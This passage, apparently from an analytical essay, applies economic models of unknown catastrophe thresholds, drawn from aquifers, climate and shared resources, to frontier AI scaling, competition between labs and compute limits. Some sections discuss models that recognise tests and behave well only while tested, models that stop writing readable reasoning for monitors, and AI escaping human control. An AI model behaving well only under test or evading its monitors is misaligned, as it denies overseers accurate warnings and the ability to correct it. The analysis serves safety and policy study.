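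Even without such signs, the passage of time can change policy. Li and colleagues describe a climate model by Gerlagh and Liski in which people don't know whether a yearly risk of catastrophe exists. If they start at even odds and the possible risk is 2 percent a year, fifty years without a catastrophe lower the probability that the risk exists to 27 percent. The best carbon tax then grows more slowly than the economy. It grows faster in Lemoine and Traeger's model, where each degree of warming that passes safely makes the next one riskier.

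### Does the case for going further survive other assumptions?

The argument that it may be too late for caution depends heavily on what happens after the catastrophe. Liski and Salanié's condition for choosing between their theorems compares the hazard at QE with the percentage by which one more unit of level would increase the damage there. A larger legacy is a reason to go further if that percentage is below the hazard, but a large enough legacy is a reason to pull back if the percentage is above it.

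At level 50 in the example, the hazard is 2 percent per unit. One more unit adds 0.4 percent to the damage from the first catastrophe and 4 percent to the damage from the second. So the two planners can agree about the threshold, the delay and the size of the loss at their current level, and still disagree about what to do, because they expect different losses at other levels.

A worse catastrophe doesn't necessarily weaken the fatalistic argument. Suppose the second catastrophe also brings a fixed loss of 100, whatever the level. The first imaginary planner, who has triggered nothing, should now stop at about 23 instead of 50. The second, who knows that the catastrophe is coming, should still aim for 36, because a lower level wouldn't reduce the fixed loss. QD (36) is now higher than QE (23), so the case has switched from pulling back to going further. Any fixed loss above about 50 has this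 effect. Liski and Salanié find the same pattern in their pandemic model, where a large loss of output relative to the extra deaths leads to the first theorem.

In the extreme case, the catastrophe destroys everything no matter what level is chosen. In the example, someone certain that it was coming should go to 80, just as if there were no danger.

Guillouet and Martimort reach a similar conclusion by a different argument. In their basic model, the catastrophe only ends the decision-maker's income. They note that any further harm would justify more caution, but in their model this applies only while the threshold may still be ahead. Once the decision-maker is sure of having crossed it, the speed of advance no longer affects the risk, so even a very large harm gives no reason to slow down.

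These fatalistic results all assume that nobody can stop a catastrophe once it has been triggered. Liski and Salanié say that they leave out the possibility of delaying it by lowering the level. Guillouet and Martimort suggest extending their model to let people pay to reduce the level. They expect that if the threshold were known, people might slow down just after crossing it to try to get back below it.

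Even a small chance that retreat will work can reverse the conclusion. Suppose the farmers have a legacy of 12 percent and would lose $20 million if the sea came in. If letting the water table rise had a one in ten chance of turning back seawater already on its way, it would be worth up to 0.12 × 0.1 × $20 million, or $240,000, before discounting. This value grows in proportion to the damage, including any part that is the same at every level. The case for pulling back is therefore strongest when the loss would be total, even though a total loss gave the strongest case for carrying on when nothing could prevent it.

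Hazard-rate models in which people can influence the risk also often favor caution. Li and colleagues report that Polasky and co-authors studied a fishery facing such a risk and found that managers should keep more fish in the sea if the event would reduce the fishery's growth but not destroy the stock. Ren and Polasky later found that this result depends on each extra fish being worth as much as the last. If each extra fish is worth less than the last, the best policy may be more cautious or more aggressive, because people also want to spread their consumption over time.

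## What happens when several actors approach the same threshold?

So far, one planner has received every gain from advancing and borne every loss. Now suppose ten farmers share the aquifer equally. In the earlier example, going from ten metres to eleven was worth $1.2 million to them and carried an expected loss of $2 million, so together they should stop. But a farmer who can take all the extra water alone gains $1.2 million and bears only a tenth of the expected loss, or $200,000. That farmer follows a different stopping rule:

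own marginal gain = h × own share of D

People overuse many shared resources for this reason. But a farmer who crosses a catastrophic threshold also loses all future income, so the danger can lead people to hold back even when no authority makes them.

### When a shared danger restrains people

Diekert (2017), in *Threatening thresholds?*, worked out when this happens. Several identical users share a reservoir that refills completely every year. If the total they take in a year exceeds a fixed threshold, seawater ruins the reservoir for good. Each user gets an equal share of the total already known to be safe, and can take more at everyone's risk.

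If the users know the threshold, each compares taking a small amount every year with taking a large amount once. Suppose the reservoir holds 100 units, and ten users can take 50 a year in total, or 5 each, without crossing the threshold. A user who takes everything the others leave gets 55, but only once. In Diekert's worked example, satisfaction is the square root of the amount consumed, and each year counts for 80 percent as much as the one before. Taking 5 units every year is then worth √5 / 0.2, or 11.2, while taking 55 once is worth √55, or 7.4. Nobody gains by taking more while the others stay at 5, so staying at the threshold is an equilibrium. If the users can safely take only 20 a year in total, staying gives each of them 2 units a year, worth 7.1, while taking 82 once is worth 9.1. Restraint then fails, even though all ten would be better off if it held.

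Now suppose the users know only that the threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere from 0 to 100. The table uses Diekert's formula to show the total the users reach in this case and the risk of crossing the threshold on the way.

| Highest safe total so far | One owner | Five users | Ten users |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 39 (13%) | 63 (46%) | 92 (88%) |
| 50 | stay | 54 (8%) | 75 (50%) |
| 65 | stay | stay | stay |

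At 65, ten users acting separately do exactly what a single owner would do. At 30, they have less to lose and take a far more dangerous step than the owner would. Patience also makes users more cautious. Diekert chose the low weight on later years to make the effect easy to see. If each year counted for 95 percent as much as the one before, ten users would stay put at about 43 or above, and a single owner at about 34 or above.

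The users take the whole step in the first year, because splitting it up would delay the gains without making the step safer. If they survive, they stay at the new level. They usually go too far, since each keeps the extra water while the others bear most of the risk. However, a user who tries a higher level and survives shows everyone else that it is safe but gets no reward for the information, which discourages large steps. Diekert could not rule out that this sometimes leads to too little exploration, though in this example adding users always makes the step larger.

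There is also always a worse equilibrium, in which everyone tries to empty the reservoir at once, because holding back achieves nothing if the others are about to ruin it anyway. Diekert finds that caution is fairly robust to the fear that others will do this. In the example with ten users, a user who thinks there is a 50 percent chance that all the others will take as much as they can should still hold back over a wide range of safe levels.

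If the harm arrives late, it is harder to dismiss the fear that someone has already crossed the threshold. Diekert treats the chance that past steps have already triggered a catastrophe as a further reason to discount the future, and users who discount more take larger steps. All users therefore become less cautious when they suspect that another user has already gone too far.

The threat also restrains people less when their use permanently drains the resource. Diekert gives the example of a mine whose shafts may collapse if its owners together extract too much in one year. Without this threat, the owners would race to empty the mine. The threat limits how much they take in the early years, but the limit no longer matters once the mine is nearly empty.

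All of this assumes that everyone bears the loss. If two companies are raising the dose of similar drugs, and only the first to reach a harmful dose has to pay, its rival loses nothing and learns where the limit is. Each company then has a reason to let the other go first and copy whatever proves safe, so competition may slow the advance unless being ahead is very profitable. Courts can create this incentive by making whoever causes the harm pay for it, but only if someone is still able to pay afterward.

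### Do people cooperate in practice?

In *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes*, Barrett introduced the idea that a known threshold can keep a group cooperating, writing that in such cases "nature herself enforces an agreement to avoid catastrophe". In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) tested this idea with 400 students in Magdeburg, Germany, who played a game in groups of ten.

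Each student received €11 and could buy up to ten poker chips for a common pool at €0.10 each, and up to ten more at €1 each. Every chip in the pool paid each player €0.05. If the pool held too few chips, each player lost €15. Players first proposed a group target and pledged their own contributions, but neither was binding. They then chose once how much to contribute. In this game, the level is the number of chips the group withholds, out of a possible 200. If the group needs 150 chips in the pool to avoid the loss, the threshold is 50 chips withheld.

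When the players knew that they needed 150 chips, eight of the ten groups avoided the loss. In each of the other two, a single player gave far less than promised. When the players did not know the size of the loss, which could be anything from €10 to €20, all ten groups avoided it.

Cooperation collapsed when the number of chips needed could be anything from 100 to 200. Sixteen of the 20 groups in this condition contributed so little that they were certain to lose. The other four still had an 80 to 93 percent chance of losing, and they did lose when a spinning wheel picked the threshold. On average, players proposed that their group contribute about 166 chips in total, but the groups contributed fewer than 80.

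The reason is that a chip's value to its buyer depends on whether the threshold is known. If the group needs exactly 150 chips and the others have bought 135, the last player can spend €6 on the remaining 15 and avoid a loss of €15. If the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200, each extra chip in that range lowers the risk by one percentage point, which is worth €0.15 to the buyer. The chip also pays the buyer back €0.05, so the buyer gets €0.20 for a chip that costs €1. The same chip is worth €2 to the whole group, so all the players would be better off if everyone bought the maximum.

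A narrower range makes each chip count for more. If the range is w chips wide, buying the expensive chips makes sense for an individual only if

15/w + 0.05 ≥ 1

which means that w can be at most 15.8. Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, tested ranges on both sides of this line, again with ten groups of ten for each:

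| Chips needed | Width of range | Groups certain to avoid disaster | Players who kept their pledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 0 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 10 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | 20 | none | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | 30 | none | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | 100 | none | 18% |

The other six groups in the second row still had at least a 30 percent chance of avoiding disaster. In the next two rows, disaster occurred every time. The disaster rates in the first and last rows are identical to those from 2012, so it is safer not to count them as an independent replication.

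These results can be reconciled with Diekert, whose users can cooperate without knowing where the threshold is. Diekert's users start from a level they know is safe and need only agree to stay there. The highest level reached so far can then give everyone an obvious place to stop, as a known threshold would. The students had no tested level to return to, and had to pay to reach safety without knowing how far away it was. The experiments are therefore a better guide to cases where people must pull back from a dangerous course.

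### Later experiments

*Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025) reports an experiment in which groups of six played a game over ten rounds, so that players could see whether others kept their promises. Each player started with $40 and could give up to $4 a round. If the group gave too little in total, everyone lost 90 percent of what they had left.

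When the group knew it needed $120, the chance of avoiding disaster was 90 percent. When the amount could be anything from $0 to $240, the chance was 42 percent. Hurlstone and colleagues report 100 and 42 percent for an earlier experiment with the same rules.

These figures show that an unknown threshold leads to more disasters, but they don't show that cooperation collapses. The range is so wide that even a group that cooperated perfectly would give only about $107 and accept a 56 percent chance of disaster, because more protection would cost too much. The actual groups gave $101 on average, while purely self-interested players would have given about $11 in total. Most of the extra disasters in this game therefore came from the high cost of safety.

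In two other versions, the players learned halfway through that the range was narrower. Narrowing it to $84–156 did not help. Narrowing it to $108–132 raised the chance of success to 61 percent, but this could be luck, since each version had only ten groups. In the $108–132 version, $22 from each player would have guaranteed safety, but only two of the ten groups gave enough. Most groups aimed for about $20 per player, which left a 50 percent chance of disaster.

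### What happens when the leader of an AI race slows down?

Several economic models published in 2026 describe AI developers who compete for profit but share the risk of catastrophe. The models differ on what the leading developer achieves by slowing down, partly because some treat the danger as an unknown threshold and others as a rate.

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms facing a danger that works like an unknown threshold. The firms advance at the same speed until each decides to stop for good. Only the more advanced firm can cross the threshold, and once both have stopped, the risk ends. Each firm earns more when its own technology improves and less when its rival's does.

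Once the hazard exceeds the percentage increase in profit from another unit of progress, neither firm would go further if the other stood still. If one firm stops at this point and the other sees it, the other will stop too. Fudenberg and Koh prove that two rational firms that can see each other's decisions never go beyond this point. A firm that stops earlier can't count on the same response, since its rival may still profit from going on.

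Competition can still take rivals much too far. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, the more advanced firm gets a larger share of the market, and the hazard rises with the level. A firm whose rival never started would stop at level 1.9, with a 44 percent chance of catastrophe on the way. Two evenly matched rivals can go on to level 3.5, with a 78 percent chance. If they split the market equally regardless of who was ahead, they would stop at level 1.0, with a 22 percent chance of catastrophe.

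A leader that stops also needs its rival to notice. Until the rival does, it keeps advancing, so the leader falls behind and the danger remains. If firms take too long on average to discover that a rival has stopped, both may keep advancing until catastrophe is certain. Faster detection prevents this, but each firm would still prefer the other to stop first.

Firms also need to trust each other. If each thinks its rival will probably never stop, both race until disaster strikes. At moderate levels of trust, slightly faster detection can make matters worse, because a firm may wait for proof that its rival has stopped when it would otherwise have stopped first.

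*Cooperating against Catastrophe* contains Fudenberg and Koh's other model, mentioned earlier, in which danger is a rate that begins at a known line. Safety research steadily raises this line, so a dangerous level can become safe if a leader above the line pauses for long enough, which can't happen when the threshold is fixed.

Whether the leader should slow down depends on what its rival will do after catching up. In one example, a leader with a small lead is on the safety line. If the rival will also slow down once the firms are level, both can stay there permanently. If the rival will keep racing, slowing down gives the leader only a brief safe period and loses it the lead. Slowing down is worth 0.3396 to the leader in that case, compared with 0.3448 for racing, so it races. Permanent slowdown and constant racing are both equilibria when the danger is moderate. When the danger is low,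 the firms can't sustain a permanent slowdown, and when it is high, constant racing is no longer an equilibrium. Hidden progress makes restraint harder, because a firm can build a larger lead before its rival responds.

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan also measures danger as a rate, made up of the state and step hazards described earlier. Three labs compete to be first, and a catastrophe at any of them destroys the future profits of all. Racing labs pass through the most dangerous period in 18 months, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. A common rule that maximized their joint profits would lengthen that period to 69 months and reduce the chance to about 4 percent. Slowing down helps because safety research has more time to make each level less dangerous. Without that research, slowing down could add to the risk by keeping labs at dangerous levels for longer.

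If only one lab adopts the slower pace, its rivals only partly slow down, so the risk falls by much less than under a common rule. Gan attributes most of the excess speed to the prize for being first. But the 18 months and the 75 percent come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan set the strength of competition so that the labs would choose that speed. The results therefore estimate the effect of a common rule if labs are racing this way, but they are not evidence that labs are doing so.

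Gan also cites a 2026 model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues in which dividing the industry among more firms shifts its resources toward speed. Each firm chooses only once, so the model can't show how rivals would respond if a leader slowed down.

Restraint by one country can increase the total danger. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, considers a leading country with a rival six months behind. If the leader pauses, the rival needs 12 months to catch up, because it has been learning from the leader's progress and has less to learn as the gap closes. If the leader instead slows down under a monthly limit on risk, it becomes less likely to cause a catastrophe itself, but a catastrophe somewhere in the world becomes more likely, because the rival can catch up when both have very capable systems.

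Both countries gain if they pause together, but each still has an incentive to advance in secret. In Diekert's reservoir, this incentive never changes, so users who can hold back for one year can do so indefinitely. In Gan's model it grows, because the supply of computing power keeps increasing during the pause and would let a cheater catch up sooner. After two years, the rival could close the gap in less than six months. In Gan's example, inspections can support the pause for about 19 months before the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs more than the agreement is worth. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to 32 months, and doubling it rules out an agreement.

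## Does AI capability scaling fit these models?

The farmers can measure how far they have gone by lowering a tape into a well. AI developers could measure several things, and these don't always rise together. They have to decide which of these the threshold applies to before they can ask how close it is.

### Training compute

Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, is the easiest thing to count, and developers can estimate it before they start. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, warned that laws on advanced AI mostly assume that models become more capable through larger training runs, while companies were already turning to other methods, such as letting a model reason for longer before it answers.

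Kaplan's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) is about what AI companies should measure if they agree to slow down. Kaplan is chief science officer of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report on the paper, Kaplan writes that better algorithms have been the main source of recent growth in capability. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10^26 operations, the threshold that California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act use to define a frontier model.

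This is a serious problem for any threshold stated in compute. Suppose a dangerous capability would take a training run of 10^27 operations today, and developers agree never to exceed 10^26. If better methods divide the compute needed by g each year, then after t years

compute needed = 10^27 / g^t

and the capability comes within the limit when t = ln 10 / ln g. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) cites an older estimate of about 3 for g, based on models from 2012 to 2023, and suggests 16 to 60 for models from 2023 to 2025. The limit would last 25 months if g is 3, ten months if it is 16, and seven months if it is 60.

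The higher figures may be too high for this purpose, because they describe how quickly developers catch up with a level someone has already reached. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, found slower gains in small training runs. Between 2019 and 2025, better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. If these gains multiply, training became about 1.9 times as efficient each year. Even at that rate, the limit would last less than four years.

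So a threshold stated in compute falls toward developers even if they use no more compute than before, as if the sea were rising toward a water table that farmers hold steady. Anthropic now proposes a legal threshold of 10^25 operations, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). This would cover more of today's models, but progress at the rates above would cancel out a tenfold cut just as quickly.

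Some proposed international agreements rely on monitoring large computers. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) raises the concern that dangerous models may soon need too little compute for this to work. A reply there points out that the word "most" does not rule out Anthropic's largest models having used more than 10^26. Kaplan still calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, since experiments use it too. Unlike a cap on each training run, a cap on a company's total compute could therefore slow the discovery of better methods.

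### Loss, capability and autonomy

A measure that accounts for better algorithms, such as pretraining loss, would avoid this problem. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026), the chief scientist of OpenAI, proposes that developers compare their models by pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, after the first stage of training. Lower is better, so the level would be how far the loss has fallen.

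But the loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, in which developers reward a model for doing tasks well. The table gives the figures 机器之心 reports for four OpenAI models. The capability score combines results from many tests.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

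If OpenAI had promised not to go below a loss of 0.89, it would have had to hold back GPT-4.5 but could have released o3, which is more capable. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) also cites the gap between GPT-4o and o3 and attributes much of it to reinforcement learning.

Loss is also awkward to compare and easy to manipulate. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, notes that Anthropic splits text into smaller pieces than OpenAI does, which lowers its loss per piece. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, imagine a very capable model that would comply with any limit because it never uses the letter Z, which makes its loss infinite. Auditors would catch that trick, but perhaps not subtler ones. Larsen and colleagues still think a limit on loss would be better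 than none.

Measured capability is closer to what people fear, and it reflects all the training a model has had. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes a way to put models on one scale even if they took different tests. An overall score can still fail to reflect the one skill that matters. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that the capabilities most useful for AI research are getting harder to measure.

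Developers also can't choose this level in advance. Farmers who decide to go one metre deeper can stop after one metre, but a developer only learns how capable a model is by training it. Loss helps forecast capability, but imperfectly. A developer who might overshoot by 5 points on a capability scale would need to aim for 175 to avoid passing 180.

Developers also decide how much a model may do without human approval and how many people can use it. Unlike capability, both can fall within a day if a company takes permissions away. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking the share of AI research that AI performs and how well people oversee AI agents.

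Safe trials rule out less when danger depends on more than one variable. If danger rises with both capability and autonomy, a safe trial rules it out only for models with no more of either than the one tested. Suppose a company has safely let a weak model run its computers unsupervised, and has safely used a strong model under close supervision. It still hasn't tested a strong model unsupervised.

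The choice of scale also affects the prior. Suppose a developer at 10^26 operations is sure that the threshold lies before 10^28, but has no idea where. If every number of operations in that range is equally likely, the next tenfold increase carries a 9 percent risk. If every tenfold increase is equally likely to contain the threshold, the risk is 50 percent. Both priors are uniform, but on different scales. Temperature has a customary scale and AI does not, so an estimate of AI risk depends largely on which scale the developer chooses.

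### Do new capabilities arrive suddenly?

The overall record looks fairly smooth. The research group Epoch AI found that the best score on its capability index has risen in a straight line since September 2024, when the first reasoning models (models trained to work through a problem before answering) came out. The line rises 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models without such training. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models.

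nostalgebraist (2024), in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, reads the record as two separate changes of speed. OpenAI's rate of progress roughly doubled in 2024 and Anthropic's in late 2025, and each company's progress was roughly linear before and after. On this reading, Anthropic may simply have adopted large-scale reasoning training later, and AI need not be speeding up its own development.

Other evidence suggests less smooth progress. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* analyses Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic announced in April 2026. At the pace in its title, someone who had planned for two months of ordinary progress would have taken a step four times as large as intended, with about four times the risk if the hazard is low and constant. Anthropic credits human researchers with the gains it could identify, which counts against a feedback loop in which AI improves itself, but it did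 not publish the details.

OpenAI's loss has also fallen faster since early 2026. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) estimate in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that it fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has fallen by 0.156 a year since then. Pachocki, quoted by Davidmanheim, expects "further transformative capabilities" once the loss reaches 0.68 to 0.70, but doesn't know what they will be. OpenAI's best internal model had a loss of 0.732 in November 2026. Reaching 0.70 from there would take two and a half months at the new rate and almost a year and a half at the old one. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss.

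Some sudden gains come from the way people score tests. As Zhao and Ren (2026), in *Foundations of the Scaling Law*, explain, loss tends to fall along a smooth curve as developers add computing power, but nonlinear scoring can make abilities seem to appear from nowhere. To see why, suppose a task has r steps, a model gets each one right with probability q, and a single mistake ruins the result. If mistakes are independent,

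chance of success = q^r

| Chance of getting each step right | 10 steps | 50 steps | 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 0.5% | almost 0 |
| 95% | 60% | 8% | almost 0 |
| 98% | 82% | 36% | 2% |
| 99% | 90% | 61% | 13% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 95% | 82% |

Between the third row and the last, the model's success rate on each step rises by less than two percentage points, but its success rate on 200-step tasks rises from 2 to 82 percent. Someone who counted correct steps would see steady improvement and could have forecast the jump in whole-task success, which would look sudden to someone who tested only whole tasks.

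This weakens the case that AI progress is unpredictable, but it doesn't make the danger gradual. If a catastrophe requires 200 correct steps in a row, it depends on success on the whole task, which rises suddenly. Forecasting this rise requires knowing both q and r, and nobody knows r for an AI that escapes human control. The formula also fails for models that correct their own mistakes, because they can finish long tasks sooner than it predicts.

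### Smooth progress with a sharp result

In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superhuman AI would kill everyone. *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, on the book's companion website, accepts that AI progress can look incremental but argues that smooth causes can have sharply different effects. Its example is a nuclear chain reaction. Each neutron that splits an atom releases more neutrons, and the outcome depends on how many of these split another atom.

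Suppose a reaction starts with 1,000 neutrons. If each one leads to 0.99 new ones on average, there will almost certainly be none left after a thousand generations. If each leads to 1.01, there will be about 21 million. An engineer can move from the first case to the second by adding a little uranium.

AI research could have a similar tipping point. Progress speeds up without added effort if each improvement in AI helps researchers find more than one further improvement of the same size, and slows without added effort if it helps them find less than one. The capability record can't rule out such a tipping point, because it would look smooth until the feedback became strong enough. But the analogy doesn't show that AI research is near that point, or that passing it would be a catastrophe, since people might still be able to stop.

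### Does the threshold stay where it is?

AI may have many catastrophe thresholds. One model might help someone build a biological weapon, another might break into a power grid, and a third might escape its developer's control. If the next advance has an independent 10 percent chance of crossing each of these three thresholds, it has about a 27 percent chance of crossing at least one. A safe record on biological weapons would provide little evidence about the other two.

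AI thresholds can also move. Geology fixes the aquifer's threshold, but AI developers can raise theirs with better safeguards, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model of safety research. They can also lower it by accident. Suppose safeguards are good enough for models that score up to 190, and a company has safely reached 180. If the safeguards then weaken by 15 points, the threshold drops to 175, and the company is past it even though its models haven't become more capable.

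This could happen, for example, if models' reasoning is no longer readable. Companies monitor some models by reading the reasoning they write out before answering. 机器之心 reports that Kaplan acknowledges models with lower loss can do more tasks without writing out their reasoning. Kaplan also thinks the models that do the monitoring can improve at the same time, so it isn't clear which way the threshold moves.

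How a company reaches a capability level may also affect the risk, whereas an aquifer at ten metres is equally safe however the farmers got there, apart from any delayed harm. Kaplan argues that a limit on pretraining would push companies to rely more on reinforcement learning, which can reward bad behaviour if one of thousands of training tasks is flawed. Among four recent Claude models, those with stronger pretraining behaved better in automated audits. The smallest, Haiku 5.5, scored 3.19 for bad behaviour and the largest, Fable 5.2, scored 2.67. This is weak evidence, as Kaplan admits, because Fable 5.2 was also the most likely to notice that it was being tested.

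The safe region assumes that people can stay at a level without adding risk. But a model that is safe in a test with a thousand users may not be safe with a hundred million. If each use has a small independent chance p of triggering a catastrophe, the chance that n uses trigger one is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If p, the chance that a single use causes a catastrophe, is one in a million, then a thousand uses carry a 0.1 percent risk and a million uses carry a 63 percent risk. A thousand safe uses would show very little, because even a model with p at one in a thousand would have a 37 percent chance of getting through them without a catastrophe. This kind of risk is called state risk, and it grows with each additional copy of a model, even if nobody trains a better one.

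New tools can also make an existing model more dangerous. A model that could only answer questions when its developer tested it might later control a laboratory robot or a bank account. The developer can remove such a tool if it has kept the model on its own computers. But once it publishes the model's weights, the numbers that store what the model has learned, anyone with a copy can add tools or retrain the model to remove its safeguards, and the developer can't undo those changes. The model's capability in public use can then only stay the same or rise.

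A pause in training doesn't keep the capability level fixed either, if research continues. Larsen and colleagues point out that companies would still discover better methods, which could leak or be stolen. If a company later dropped the limit on training, it could apply all of those methods at once, and such a large step would give people no chance to notice a warning first.

### The cliff argument

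If AI does have a sharp, unseen threshold, waiting for proof of danger could be fatal. *Can we adopt a wait-and-see approach?*, from If Anyone Builds It, compares humanity to someone sprinting toward the edge of a cliff in darkness and fog.

1. Steady growth can lead to a sudden change in what a mind can do. Human brains have much the same parts as chimpanzee brains and are three or four times as large, but only humans have been to the moon.
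2. Nobody understands intelligence well enough to say where AI might undergo such a change. Engineers can't even predict the specific capabilities of their next model.
3. AI could pass the critical point quietly inside a laboratory, for example when it becomes able to automate all AI research, with no earlier accident to alert anyone.
4. People who wait until they are certain of the danger will therefore act too late.

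The conclusion doesn't require the threshold to be close, because even a small risk can outweigh the benefit of a step if the potential loss is large enough. If a catastrophe would destroy everything, a step that makes people 2 percent better off is worth taking only if its risk of causing the catastrophe is below about 2 percent.

But not knowing where the threshold is doesn't show that the next step carries even that much risk. Under the power-law prior from the aquifer, someone who knew just as little about the threshold's scale would consider each further metre less dangerous than the last. A note on the same website estimates that AI models grew about a thousandfold between GPT-2 and GPT-4, equivalent to five or six increases as large as the one from chimpanzee to human brains. None of those increases led to a runaway, but the argument doesn't imply that any of them had to. The risk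 of the next increase therefore still depends on the prior, even with the comparison to brains.

The third step therefore matters most. If AI gives no warning, people have to decide on the prior alone. According to the website, a threshold could be crossed without warning, but the wider case against superhuman AI doesn't depend on thresholds, because AI that surpassed people slowly would be just as deadly. That wider case concerns whether people could ever control such AI, a question the threshold models can't be used to answer.

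### The gradualist reply

Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, gives a sceptic's view of recursive self-improvement, the process of AI building better AI, which then builds better AI still. Without this feedback loop, there is less reason to expect a cliff, and a gradualist can argue that people will see danger coming.

On this view, weak models cause small harms before strong ones can cause large ones. A model that tried to escape and succeeded would have predecessors that tried and failed, because getting 200 steps right is harder than getting 20 right. Millions of people use these models, so someone would notice the failed attempts. Developers would fix the fault, and what they learned would raise the threshold for the next model. They would have an early warning, like the farmers whose wells taste slightly salty before the sea comes in. Stopping at the first sign of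 danger would then sacrifice much less than stopping now.

This is a strong reply because it doesn't require capabilities to grow smoothly. It requires only that warnings come early enough. If the first clear warning comes w units before the threshold, and the level rises at v units a year, people have

time to respond = w / v

If a warning comes ten points before the threshold on a capability index that rises 14 points a year, people have almost nine months to act. If the rate doubles to 28 points a year, they have just over four. A government that needs six months to act would have enough time in the first case but not in the second.

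Warnings also have to reach the people who can act on them. 机器之心 counts three Anthropic models from the second half of 2026 that the company had not released. The strongest scored 186.3 on the company's capability index, compared with 179.4 for its best public model. Outsiders therefore don't know the highest capability level reached so far until a company tells them. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, could state its main conclusions about risk in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors.

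The hardest case for the gradualist is a model that recognises tests and behaves well during them. Unlike salt in a well, such a model's faults could go undetected in testing. If stronger models are better at hiding their faults, warnings could become rarer as the danger rises, and developers might conclude that their fixes were working.

Better evidence could move people toward either side:

- **For a cliff:** developers publish forecasts of what their next models will do and are badly wrong; faults go from trivial to severe with nothing in between; models behave worse when they don't suspect a test; or each gain in AI research leads to a larger one, so that progress keeps accelerating instead of settling at a new steady rate.
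- **For gradual danger:** forecasts of specific dangerous abilities turn out right; serious faults appear first in milder forms; and fixes still work in stronger models, including when auditors have checked that the models don't know they are in a test.

So far, the record of AI capabilities is closer to the gradualist model, though the pace has varied and capabilities have occasionally jumped. The record is much weaker evidence that people will notice danger and correct it in time, because that also depends on safeguards and on what companies disclose.

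| Assumption | Aquifer or climate | AI | Effect on the conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| One number gives the level | Depth or temperature | Compute, loss, capability and autonomy can disagree | A safe record covers only the combinations people have tried |
| People know how far they are stepping | Farmers can stop after a metre; warming has momentum | Developers learn a model's capability after training it | Aim to stop short of the highest acceptable level |
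| The threshold stays put | Physics or geology fixes it | Safeguards can raise or lower it; better methods lower any threshold stated in compute | Past safety can expire |
| Standing still is safe | True for the aquifer if crossing would show at once | Copies and new tools can add danger | A pause in training leaves some risk in place |
| The level can fall | Water tables can rise; warming is slow to reverse | Companies can withdraw permissions but not published weights | Be most cautious about releases that nobody can undo |
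| The threshold is sharp and gives no warning | Assumed in the basic models | Disputed | Without warnings, the prior decides; with early ones, people can advance and correct |

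## Is it better to learn by scaling up or by waiting?

Farmers whose wells would turn salty as soon as they crossed a threshold can learn more about where it is only by going deeper. AI developers have more options: they can build a stronger model and see what happens, let more people use the one they have, or keep its capability fixed while they study it. Economists who have modelled this choice disagree about whether to hurry, largely because they assume the information comes from different sources.

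### Information that comes with time

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2023) describe an economy whose sectors can switch from an old technology to a faster-growing new one, such as AI. The new technology may turn out to be disastrous. If so, the disaster strikes at an unpredictable date, and from then on the technology does more harm than good wherever people use it. Some sectors that have switched by then can't switch back.

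The date does not depend on how many sectors have switched, and a sector that still uses the old technology suffers no damage. People can therefore learn about the danger at no risk by holding back. If a disaster that is coming has a chance λ of striking each year, then after t quiet years

odds that a disaster is coming = starting odds × e^(−λt)

In Acemoglu and Lensman's example, the starting probability is 20 percent and λ is 5 percent. The probability falls to about 8 percent after 20 years without a catastrophe and 3 percent after 40. The best plan is to switch the least dangerous sectors first and move faster as the probability falls.

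The old technology in the example grows by 2 percent a year. If the new one grows by 2.6 percent, full adoption should take about 40 years. If it grows by 3.8 percent, full adoption should take almost 60, although by their formula the first sectors switch sooner, after about 9 years instead of 18. A faster-growing technology does more damage if it goes wrong, because the damage grows with its capability. Faster growth also puts more of the benefit in the distant future, so a delay of a few years loses relatively little of it.

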